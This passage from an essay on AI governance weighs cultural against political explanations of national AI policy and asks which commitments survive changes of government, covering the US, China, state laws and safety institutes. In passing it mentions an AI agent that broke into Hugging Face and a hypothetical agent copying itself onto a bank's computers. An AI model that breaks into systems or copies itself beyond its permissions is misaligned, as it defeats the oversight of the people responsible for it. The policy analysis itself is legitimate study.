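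The theory does better at explaining why countries react differently to the same event than at predicting what each will do next. A fair test would be to ask specialists in the theory for predictions, then compare how the American and South Korean governments responded to the Hugging Face break-in. Without advance predictions, almost any response could be interpreted to fit one vision or another.

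### What leaders assume about conflict

Strategic culture is a set of assumptions about conflict that leaders rarely think to question. In *Caveat Emptor* (2023), a presentation on the idea, the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston organises these assumptions around how common conflict is, how well force works, and how far disputes are zero-sum, with one side gaining only what the other loses. Extreme militarists give the highest answer to all three questions, and extreme pacifists give the lowest.

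The question about zero-sum disputes matters most for AI because its answer is close to what the race model calls enmity. If American leaders assume that China's gain is their loss, they would be expected to reject a joint slowdown under either party, even when it would make both countries safer. Johnston looks for such assumptions in metaphors, historical analogies, and arguments that nobody makes. The White House's phrase "roadmap to victory" in AI suggests a zero-sum view. But Amodei has argued publicly that AI companies should slow down, and Sanders has discussed cooperation with Chinese scientists, so not all prominent Americans take a zero-sum race for granted.

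Johnston is also one of the best critics of strategic culture as an explanation. He argues that some scholars in the 1970s and 1980s explained everything by it, so no evidence could prove them wrong. Others in the 1980s treated it as something leaders use to justify decisions made for other reasons. Even if leaders hold these assumptions, they may not act on them because of domestic opposition, the routines of their organisations or what an adversary does. Johnston therefore wants researchers to test strategic culture against other explanations instead of assuming that it matters.

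One country can also have several strategic cultures. Johnston finds three in China: a militaristic one with roots in Maoism, a more ordinary concern with national interests and sovereignty, and a liberal one based on trust in trade and international institutions to limit conflict. Leaders from these three camps would want very different AI policies. Politics in Beijing determines which camp sets policy, although culture may limit the choices.

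Johnston warns that Americans and Chinese are especially likely to exaggerate how different they are from each other. Many Americans see the Chinese as masters of long-term strategy and deception, while Chinese people often see Americans as bent on domination and themselves as naturally peaceful. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues give an example from 2019, when Kiron Skinner, the State Department's director of policy planning, described competition with China as "a fight with a really different civilization". She said the United States had not had one before, which overlooks its war with Japan. If officials believe a rival's whole civilisation is the problem, they will see less point in negotiating over something as narrow as AI testing.

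### Whether human control means the same thing everywhere

Governments might also agree on a sentence but understand its words differently. Younas suggests that fairness can mean equity in rights-based Western ethics, social harmony in Confucian thought and divine justice in Islamic law. The phrase "human control" could be just as ambiguous.

Some Chinese principles for AI draw on Confucian ideas. Global Policy's *Contextualizing China's AI Governance* traces the phrase "optimizing symbiosis" to a philosophy of harmony among people and between people and their surroundings, which now include machines. Nesta, a British innovation charity, notes that harmony has a special place in official Chinese discussions of AI ethics, but that people in China debate how to apply it.

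Chinese officials worry about machines that act independently, though we would expect them to worry less if harmony had replaced control as the aim. China's recent ethics guidelines, described in IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, list "weakening of human oversight" as one of six major risks and make controllability a principle. The guidelines cover AI agents, the kind of system that broke into Hugging Face.

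A defender of the cultural view could reply that Chinese and American officials have different people in mind when they say that humans must stay in control. The same Chinese list of risks includes disruption of public order, so Chinese officials might think a chatbot that helps dissidents organise is out of control, while American officials might think it is well behaved. But one-party rule could explain this difference as easily as Confucianism, which is also part of democratic Taiwan's heritage.

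Researchers could test this by giving officials in both countries the same 20 descriptions of incidents and asking which ones count as a loss of control. If the officials agreed about an agent that copies itself onto a bank's computers but disagreed about the chatbot, they could still cooperate on the first kind of incident. If they disagreed about the bank too, better phone lines would not fix the incident channel between Washington and Beijing, because the two sides would still disagree about which incidents count.

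### When culture is the excuse

Governments can also use cultural language to hide political motives. The best-known case is the debate over "Asian values" in the 1990s. *Asian Values and the Universality of Human Rights* (Li) quotes a 1991 Chinese government paper, which said that because of differences in history and culture, "countries differ in their understanding and practice of human rights". At the World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna in 1993, China, Singapore, Malaysia and Iran argued for making allowances for such differences. *Human Rights* (Nickel, 2020) says Western delegates tended to see this as an excuse for repression. The conference declared that all human rights are "universal, indivisible and interdependent".

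The economist Amartya Sen gave the most famous reply in *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997). He pointed out that Asia has about 60% of the world's people and no single set of values. Authoritarian governments liked to cite Confucius, but when a follower asked him how to serve a prince, he answered, "Tell him the truth even if it offends him." In the third century BC, the Indian emperor Ashoka had calls for tolerance of other people's beliefs carved in stone. Western classics also contain plenty of support for order and discipline, and Sen doubted that Confucius was more authoritarian than Plato or St Augustine.

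Sen argued that a large tradition contains material for both sides, so someone has to choose which parts to call its essence, and those who choose are often in power. He did not claim that Confucius was a democrat. In a later lecture, reported by Martin in *Asian Values, American Priorities*, Sen described the official view of Asian culture as partly a reaction to Western claims of superiority. On this account, a political dispute helped produce what looked like an ancient cultural difference.

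The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong applied this worry to AI. Wong (2020), in *Cultural Differences as Excuses?*, argues roughly as follows:

1. People who want to ignore an ethical value can claim that their culture lacks it. A government might say that its people don't care about privacy.
2. They can also claim that their culture has a conflicting value, such as a belief that state intervention is good.
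3. Human rights seem to answer both excuses, because they are meant to apply everywhere.
4. But supporters of a human rights approach to AI have mostly neglected culture, so their approach may not apply straightforwardly outside the West and is philosophically incomplete.
5. They therefore need to include cultural values, both to justify the approach and to make it work.

Wong thinks that some claimed cultural differences are excuses but others are real, and argues that ignoring the real ones makes the false ones harder to answer.

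The first two steps describe surveillance better than catastrophic risk. No government has much to gain by claiming that mass death is acceptable in its culture. Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996) makes a similar point about basic rights, such as freedom from arbitrary killing and slavery. Governments that violate these rights usually deny it and seldom appeal to culture in their defense. Culture has a larger role in disputes over less widely accepted rights, but even those disputes are often about which rights should come first rather than what they mean.

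The reasons governments gave for resisting common AI rules between 2023 and 2026 fit this pattern. American officials cited sovereignty and competition, British ministers cited access to models, and Pakistan's foreign minister cited access to technology. But Western governments can also use Wong's second excuse. An American official who opposes testing could say that free enterprise is part of the national character, much as a Singaporean minister once appealed to order. We could test whether this is an excuse by checking whether the same official respects free enterprise when it is inconvenient. The American administration praised free enterprise in January 2025 but stopped Anthropic from offering two models to foreigners in June 2026.

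Wong's later steps are more convincing, though perhaps not as a criticism of human rights in particular. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points to justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *Three challenges for a global AI ethics*, agrees with Wong that some cultures give less weight to individual rights than to the community. This difference hardly matters for catastrophic risk, since a disaster that kills millions of people would harm both individuals and communities.

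Coeckelbergh takes culture seriously but concludes that the main obstacles to global governance of AI seem to be political, including nationalism and competition between states. Nationalism and competition can also make culture look like a bigger obstacle than it is. The United States and the European Union talk about human rights as part of their competition with China, and China responds by emphasising social stability and rejecting Western approaches. Each side may believe what it says, but the rivalry gives both a reason to say it more often.

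### American distrust of international control

A cultural theorist could trace Trump's rejection of global control over AI to a tradition of distrusting distant authority that is as old as the country. Someone else could call it a Republican position, or simply what any country would say while its companies were ahead. These explanations predict different things:

| | Old tradition | Party position | Interest of the leading power |
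|---|---|---|---|
| A Democrat becomes president | The distrust continues | It fades | It continues while the country leads |
| China takes the lead in AI | The distrust continues | It depends on who is in office | The United States asks for limits |
| The United States would run the system | Some distrust remains | Many Republicans still object | The objection mostly disappears |

American history does not clearly support the explanation that the United States has a tradition of distrusting international control. The Senate refused to let the country join the League of Nations after the First World War, but President Woodrow Wilson had campaigned hard to join, so Americans themselves were divided. In 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected. A country with a settled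 distrust of international control would not have made that proposal, but a leading power might have, because the plan would have stopped other countries from catching up while letting the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working.

The record on AI partly supports the party explanation. Biden's administration endorsed two international declarations on military AI, and Trump's refused to endorse the next one. But neither administration offered to let an international body inspect American companies or stop them from training a model. The interest of the leading power can explain this similarity, whereas party can't. Bessent's hope of spreading American "best practices" and values around the world also suggests that the Trump administration objects more to control by others than to international rules themselves.

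Most voters in a small 2024 survey favoured international management of AI's risks, which suggests that the tradition has little public support. It could still affect policy because the Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so 34 can block one if all 100 vote. The distrust can therefore become national policy without being widespread, as long as it is common among one party's senators. Tradition, party and law would then all contribute to the result.

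The party in power probably explains the changes in American policy, and the country's lead in AI probably explains most of what stayed the same. This is uncertain because the United States has led throughout the period, so nobody has seen how it would behave if it fell behind. The best evidence for the influence of a cultural tradition would be a Democratic president refusing binding limits even after China had taken the lead, since that would be hard to explain otherwise.

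An experiment could provide some evidence sooner. Researchers could describe the same inspection scheme to three random groups of Americans and change only who runs it: the United Nations, an alliance led by the United States, or a joint office with China. If people in both parties disliked all three versions, a shared tradition would become a more plausible explanation. If only Republicans objected, and mostly to the United Nations, party would be the better explanation. If the objections disappeared for the American-led alliance, people probably disliked losing control to others. The experiment would measure public opinion rather than the president's views, but senators have to answer to the public.

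### When the dispute is only about words

Some of the disagreement over political and cultural explanations is about definitions. If a theorist counts parties, laws and rivalries as culture, every change of policy after an election becomes a cultural change, and no discovery about AI policy could count against the theory. Defenders of political explanations can make their theory just as hard to disprove by calling every value an interest. If both sides expect the same things to happen after the next change of government, they disagree only about what to call them.

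If political and cultural explanations give different answers, the difference affects how to persuade people. *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* describes cultural values as "cognitively prior to facts" in public conflicts over risk. If that is true of AI, another alarming test result will do little to persuade people who dislike regulation. They might listen to a general or a business leader, especially one who proposes a remedy they can accept. A minister who keeps quiet because of a rival country may already believe the warning. She needs proof that the rival will slow down too.

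The right design for institutions also depends on which explanation is correct. If countries understand control differently, negotiators should spend their time on definitions and worked examples of incidents. If their interests conflict, better wording will achieve little, and the agreement will need inspections, or guaranteed access to AI for countries that fear being shut out.

How long an agreement lasts also depends on the cause. An agreement that rests on one party's support could end at the next election. One that suits two rivals could last until the balance between them changes. If the agreement also fits values that most people in a country hold, a new leader who wants to leave it will have to argue against some of his own supporters. If it offends those values, opposition parties will be able to campaign against it.

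## What cooperation survives a change of government

If national positions change with governments, negotiators need to know which commitments the next government can undo. Trump could revoke Biden's executive order on AI on his own, but his administration has tried and so far failed to override state AI laws.

### How hard each commitment is to undo

The table runs roughly from the easiest commitment to undo to the hardest:

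| Commitment | What it takes to undo it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Another speech | Burnham's warning of a tipping point |
| Declaration | Ignoring it | Bletchley |
| Executive order | The president's signature | Biden's order of 2023 |
| Agency without its own statute | A minister's decision to cut its budget or change its job | AISI |
| Contract with a company | Renegotiation, or either side walking away | CAISI's testing agreements |
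| Treaty | In the United States, usually the president's decision and a period of notice | The UN climate convention |
| Statute | A vote of the legislature and usually the signature of a president or governor | California's SB 53 |

Treaties are the hardest of these commitments for the United States to make, because they need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. They don't rank higher because a president may be able to leave one without the Senate's consent. Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* describes this as the mainstream legal view, provided that international law allows the withdrawal and neither the Senate's resolution of approval nor a statute limits it. The Supreme Court declined to decide the question in 1979, after President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, and has never settled it.

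Senate approval gives an international agreement little protection, as the UN climate convention shows. The Senate approved the convention without opposition in 1992, but in January 2026 Trump announced that the United States would leave it. The withdrawal will take effect on 27 February 2027, a year after formal notice, according to E&E News' *Clock starts ticking for US withdrawal from climate treaty*. Some scholars think he lacks the power to do this alone. *Withdrawing from the UN Climate Negotiations* (2026) cites the law professor Harold Koh, who argued in 2018 that no president may unilaterally leave an international agreement.

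According to the Just Security article, the Senate's original approval still counts, so a later president might be able to rejoin just as easily. The think tank CNAS (2026) warns that letting presidents leave and rejoin at will creates "profound instability" in American foreign relations. Senators who wanted an AI treaty to last could write limits on withdrawal into their resolution of approval, though a president might challenge those limits in court.

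Repealing a federal statute is harder because it takes both houses of Congress and usually the president, and 41 senators can block most bills. A British prime minister with a firm majority in the House of Commons can get a statute repealed much more easily, so statutes offer less protection in Britain than in the United States.

A government can also stop cooperating without formally leaving, so a list of members can overstate how much cooperation remains. In 2025 the United States still belonged to the climate convention, but it missed key meetings and failed to submit a mandatory emissions report.

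### Alliances and the Paris Agreement

Political scientists have studied whether new leaders break their predecessors' promises, though mostly in areas other than technology. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, examined bilateral military alliances between 1919 and 2001. They separated ordinary successions from those in which the new leader relied on different social groups for support. Such a change in supporters was associated with ending alliances before their scheduled dates in nondemocracies, but not in democracies.

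Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, extended the work to votes at the UN General Assembly, economic sanctions and trade. Democracies were at least as steady as nondemocracies in all these areas, and often steadier. Trade was a partial exception, because new leaders with different supporters tended to change trade policy in both kinds of country.

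*Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed* (Mattes 2023) gives two reasons why democracies tend to keep a steady foreign policy. A democratic leader needs the support of a large part of the population, so successive leaders usually have some supporters in common. Legislatures, courts and officials can also block a leader who wants change. When South Africa's government tried to leave the International Criminal Court, for example, judges ruled that it needed parliament's approval, and the country is still a member.

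Since 2016, every change of party in the White House has led to a change in American membership of the Paris climate agreement. The United States signed in April 2016 under Obama, left in November 2020 under Trump, rejoined in February 2021 under Biden and left again in January 2026 under Trump, according to a timeline from the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

Trump's withdrawal from the Paris Agreement can't refute a study of eighty years of alliances, since it is a single case and Paris is not an alliance. But it fits Mattes's explanation quite well, because neither of her reasons for continuity applied. Obama had joined Paris without a Senate vote, so the legislature did not constrain Trump. The two parties' supporters also disagreed strongly about climate policy, so their small overlap gave him little reason to stay. The United States did stay in NATO throughout Trump's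 first term. He often complained about the alliance, but Congress voted overwhelmingly to support it.

Comparing Paris with the older climate convention also suggests that broad support matters more than an agreement's legal form. A president acting alone could withdraw from either. Yet the convention, which both parties had supported, lasted through five changes of party in the White House before Trump abandoned it after the sixth. Less than five months after the first change of party that Paris faced, Trump announced that he would leave it.

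Growing polarization could lead presidents to abandon more agreements, as happened with Paris. Myrick (2026), in *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*, describes a survey experiment with 4,000 Americans before the 2024 election. Participants read about a president's response to a crisis with a foreign adversary. They tended to approve when the president came from their own party and to disapprove of the same response from the other party's president. A president with voters like these risks little by breaking a promise the other party made.

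Myrick's main case is Obama's nuclear deal with Iran. The White House expected some moderate Republicans to support it, but no Republican support came in time to make the deal bipartisan. During the talks, Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Iran's leaders that a future president could easily reverse any agreement, and Trump did withdraw from the deal. A Chinese negotiator would have similarly good reason to doubt that an AI slowdown offered by only one American party would last.

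So far, AI divides American voters less than climate change does, since Republicans and Democrats are about equally worried about it. But in Congress, the areas where Myrick still finds agreement include technological competitiveness and national defence. That agreement makes it easier to continue racing China than to keep a promise to slow down. An AI agreement would probably last longer if both parties saw it as protecting the country from hackers or biological weapons than if they saw it as a concession.

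### How quickly small risks add up

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the opposition's attitude matters. Suppose two governments make an agreement that ends if either withdraws. In each term, each government has a 40% chance of replacement, and a new government has a 50% chance of withdrawing. The chance that one country stays in for one term is:

1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

Both countries have to stay in for three terms, so the agreement has to pass this test six times:

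0.8⁶ ≈ 26%

If negotiators win enough support from opposition parties to cut the chance of withdrawal to 10%, each country's chance of staying in for a term rises to 0.96, and the agreement's chance of lasting becomes:

0.96⁶ ≈ 78%

The governments change just as often in both cases. If every new government withdrew, the figure would be only 0.6⁶, or about 5%.

These calculations assume independence, meaning that what happens in one country or term doesn't affect the chances in another. This assumption is probably false, because voters in many countries can turn against their governments at once, as British and American voters did in 2024. If our two governments always changed together and made the same decision, the agreement would face three tests instead of six, and its chance of surviving would be 0.8³, or about 51%.

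Outcomes in successive terms of office are also connected, because an opposition party usually keeps its view for longer than one election. Suppose each country's opposition is equally likely to be firmly for or against the agreement. A country with a friendly opposition always stays in, while one with a hostile opposition stays in only if the government survives all three terms, which has a probability of 0.6³ = 0.216. The average for one country is 0.608, so the probability that both countries stay in is 0.608² ≈ 37%. A negotiator who could find out what the opposition thought would do better still, by choosing partners or provisions that both parties accept.

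The model also leaves out governments that change position while in office. It treats every withdrawal as final, although the United States has rejoined the Paris Agreement once.

### The network of safety institutes

The national institutes that test AI models formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, about two weeks after Trump won the election. Its members came from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The network's *Mission statement* (2024) said it was meant to start "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety".

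In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name also suited an American administration that had already removed "safety" from its own institute's name. Britain became the network's coordinator.

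The work continued under the new name. In 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, for independent organisations that test AI models. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable and find out what a model can do at its best. The members plan to focus on AI agents next. All ten original members, including the United States, were still on the list.

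This is a better result than you would expect from the invented numbers. If each of ten members had an 80% chance of staying for a term, the chance of all ten staying would be only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The network hasn't yet existed for a full American presidential term, but it has survived the change of president that seemed most likely to break it up.

It probably survived because membership requires so little. The members agree on methods, which help companies and governments compare test results, and nobody has to delay a model. The membership list also doesn't show how much the American institute contributes. If the members had tried to set a common limit on dangerous capabilities, a new name might not have been enough to keep the United States in.

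### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned the International AI Safety Report. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member of an advisory panel. The report's chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, confirmed that the United States had declined to back this edition. American officials had commented on earlier drafts, and the Commerce Department was listed as a backer of the previous edition. It is unclear whether the United States objected to the content or was avoiding another international commitment.

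The *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out anyway, with the support of China, Britain and the European Union. The experts who wrote it had full control over its content, so no government could stop it by refusing to agree. This is an advantage over an agreement that ends when one member leaves. If each member has the invented 80% chance of staying through each term, we would expect about five of ten members to remain after three terms, but the chance of keeping all ten would be roughly one in 800.

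A scientific report can go ahead without the United States, because its findings are just as true without American endorsement. A limit on frontier models would work much less well, because most of the leading developers are American. The remaining members could keep every promise and still have little effect on the danger.

### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI while Trump has been president. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including theft of a model's weights and loss of control. New York's RAISE Act gives developers about 72 hours to report an incident, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from a security policy centre in Geneva. Illinois requires annual independent audits of frontier developers.

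Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, reports that the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The White House then tried to put the ban into a defence bill. When that failed, it ordered the Justice Department to challenge the states. Trahan is a Democratic member of Congress trying to pass her own AI bill, but the Senate vote is a matter of public record, and almost every Republican senator voted against the ban.

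Several state laws are safer than one if the threats to them are independent. If each of the three states had a 20% chance of repealing its law (another invented number), the chance of losing all three would be 0.2³, or less than 1%. But the most likely threat is an act of Congress, which could override all three laws, so the risks are not independent.

That threat doesn't come only from opponents of regulation. In June 2026, Trahan and a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte, published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would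 let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A federal law could protect people in every state, including those that have passed no AI laws, but a future Congress could then weaken that protection everywhere by changing a single law.

### What the new Congress could change

Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress on 3 January 2027. Two days after the election, Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026) reported that they were on track for at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and more than 250 of the 435 House seats. Hashim thought they might reach 56 and 261 (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026).

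Even on Hashim's higher figures, Democrats would need four Republican senators to get most bills past the Senate's 60-vote threshold, and then Trump's signature. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so if everyone voted they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim thinks Trump might sign, since he hates losing and AI companies will probably soften their opposition. Hashim expects a law requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models in the first few months of 2027.

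Trahan wants Congress to start with an updated version of the FRONTIER Act, which she and Obernolte introduced in the summer. Independent evaluators would work inside the largest AI companies, and developers would have to report near misses as well as serious incidents. If a developer failed to deal with a catastrophic risk, the government could order it to fix the problem or pause the model. The act would cover loss of control much better than Trump's order of June 2026, and a later president could not repeal it without Congress.

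The Democrats may not agree on such a bill. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) point out in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that the party won with many different kinds of candidate and little consensus on AI. Voters who are angry about data centres or jobs may also want Congress to deal with those problems first.

Congress could make existing institutions more durable without inventing new rules. The June draft would write some existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). If Congress did this for the American testing institute and gave it a duty to study loss of control, a commerce secretary could no longer drop the subject by rewriting the institute's mandate. The institute would still need funding every year, so a hostile Congress could cut its budget.

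Democrats can begin investigations without Trump's consent. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the inquiries that members have promised, including some into AI companies. Committees could, for example, demand the administration's unpublished framework for testing frontier models. But Morrison Foerster warns that subpoenas are difficult to enforce, and most disputes over them end in a compromise.

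More scrutiny could discourage companies from making voluntary commitments. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, tells companies to think carefully before making such commitments and to check that they match what the companies tell Congress and regulators. Companies that follow this advice may keep more of their promises, but they may also make fewer, and voluntary testing would then become less common just when Congress was deciding whether to require it.

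Congress cannot negotiate with China on the president's behalf, so the midterms will probably change America's domestic rules sooner than its international commitments. Congressional votes in favor of an agreement might still help, as they did for NATO, by showing other governments that members of both parties support it.

### Whether China's commitments are steadier

China's language about human control of AI has been steady since 2023, but Xi Jinping has led the country throughout that period, so no successor has had to decide whether to keep his commitments. China may therefore not be the more reliable partner, even though Xi doesn't have to win a competitive election.

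Research on alliances gives some reason for doubt. Leeds and colleagues found that nondemocracies tended to break commitments after their leaders' supporters changed, as a new leader may depend on a small group with very different interests. It is uncertain how far this applies to China, because Xi's successor would presumably come from the same Communist Party and might rely on many of the same people. A one-party state with rare successions could keep its commitments for decades and then break several within a year of a new leader taking over.

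Suppose, using invented numbers, that China has a 10% chance of a new leader in each term, and that a new leader would withdraw 80% of the time. China's chance of staying in for three terms is (1 − 0.1 × 0.8)³, or about 78%, compared with 51% for a country with the 40% and 50% chances used earlier. China would be the steadier partner even though its new leaders were much more likely to withdraw. But this calculation leaves out withdrawals by sitting leaders, and Xi stopped endorsing the declarations on military AI after 2023.

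Secret cheating is a bigger problem than open withdrawal. If an American company broke an agreement, its employees might talk to journalists, state officials might sue, and a congressional committee might demand its records. Foreign governments would have fewer ways to learn about a violation in China. So a Chinese commitment could appear to last longer partly because it is harder to tell when it has ended.

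Elections may even help to enforce an agreement. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* models countries that refuse to cooperate with a leader they catch cheating, but only while that leader stays in office. Voters then have a reason to remove the leader, if that isn't too difficult, so that cooperation can resume. Chinese citizens can't easily remove theirs. The mechanism also depends on somebody noticing the cheating and on voters minding it, and Myrick's survey gives some reason to doubt that American voters would mind.

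For an agreement with China, inspections are probably worth more than promises about what future leaders will do. They would also be useful to China, whose leaders have to worry about the next American election.

### The case for commitments that are easy to undo

Governments have less reason to refuse an agreement they can easily leave, so insisting on a treaty may result in no agreement at all. With invented numbers again, suppose a demanding treaty has a 10% chance of being agreed and a 78% chance of lasting if agreed, while a modest arrangement has chances of 80% and 26%. The chance of getting a lasting agreement is then 0.1 × 0.78 ≈ 8% for the treaty and 0.8 × 0.26 ≈ 21% for the modest arrangement. Pursuing the treaty is better only if it would reduce the danger more than about 2.7 times as much as the modest arrangement would.

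Modest arrangements can also grow. GCSP argues that states almost never begin with a comprehensive regime for a new technology, and that civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all started with narrow, practical steps. The network of institutes has grown this way so far, from a statement of intent in Seoul to an organisation and then to shared guidance. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. The September summit produced no formal AI agreement, but officials who have used the planned incident line a few times will at least know whom to contact when a crisis comes.

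The history of the climate convention suggests that habit is not enough to keep a country in an agreement. The convention began as a general framework with, at American insistence, a non-binding aim for emissions, and governments later built the Paris Agreement on it. More than three decades of annual meetings gave the United States long experience of climate diplomacy but did not keep it in either agreement. The officials who attend such meetings develop habits of cooperation, but a new president can replace those officials or stop them from attending.

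Easy exits also suit AI agreements because a rule that fits today's models may be useless or harmful in two years. Mattes accepts that foreign policy should change after a real shock, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and worries mainly about changes made without good reason. An agreement can allow justified changes and discourage unjustified ones by requiring notice before a country leaves. Trump announced in June 2017 that he would withdraw the United States from the Paris Agreement, but its terms kept the country in until November 2020, and Biden brought it back three and a half months later. If an AI testing agreement required a year's notice, a government that wanted to leave would have to let inspectors in for another generation or two of models.
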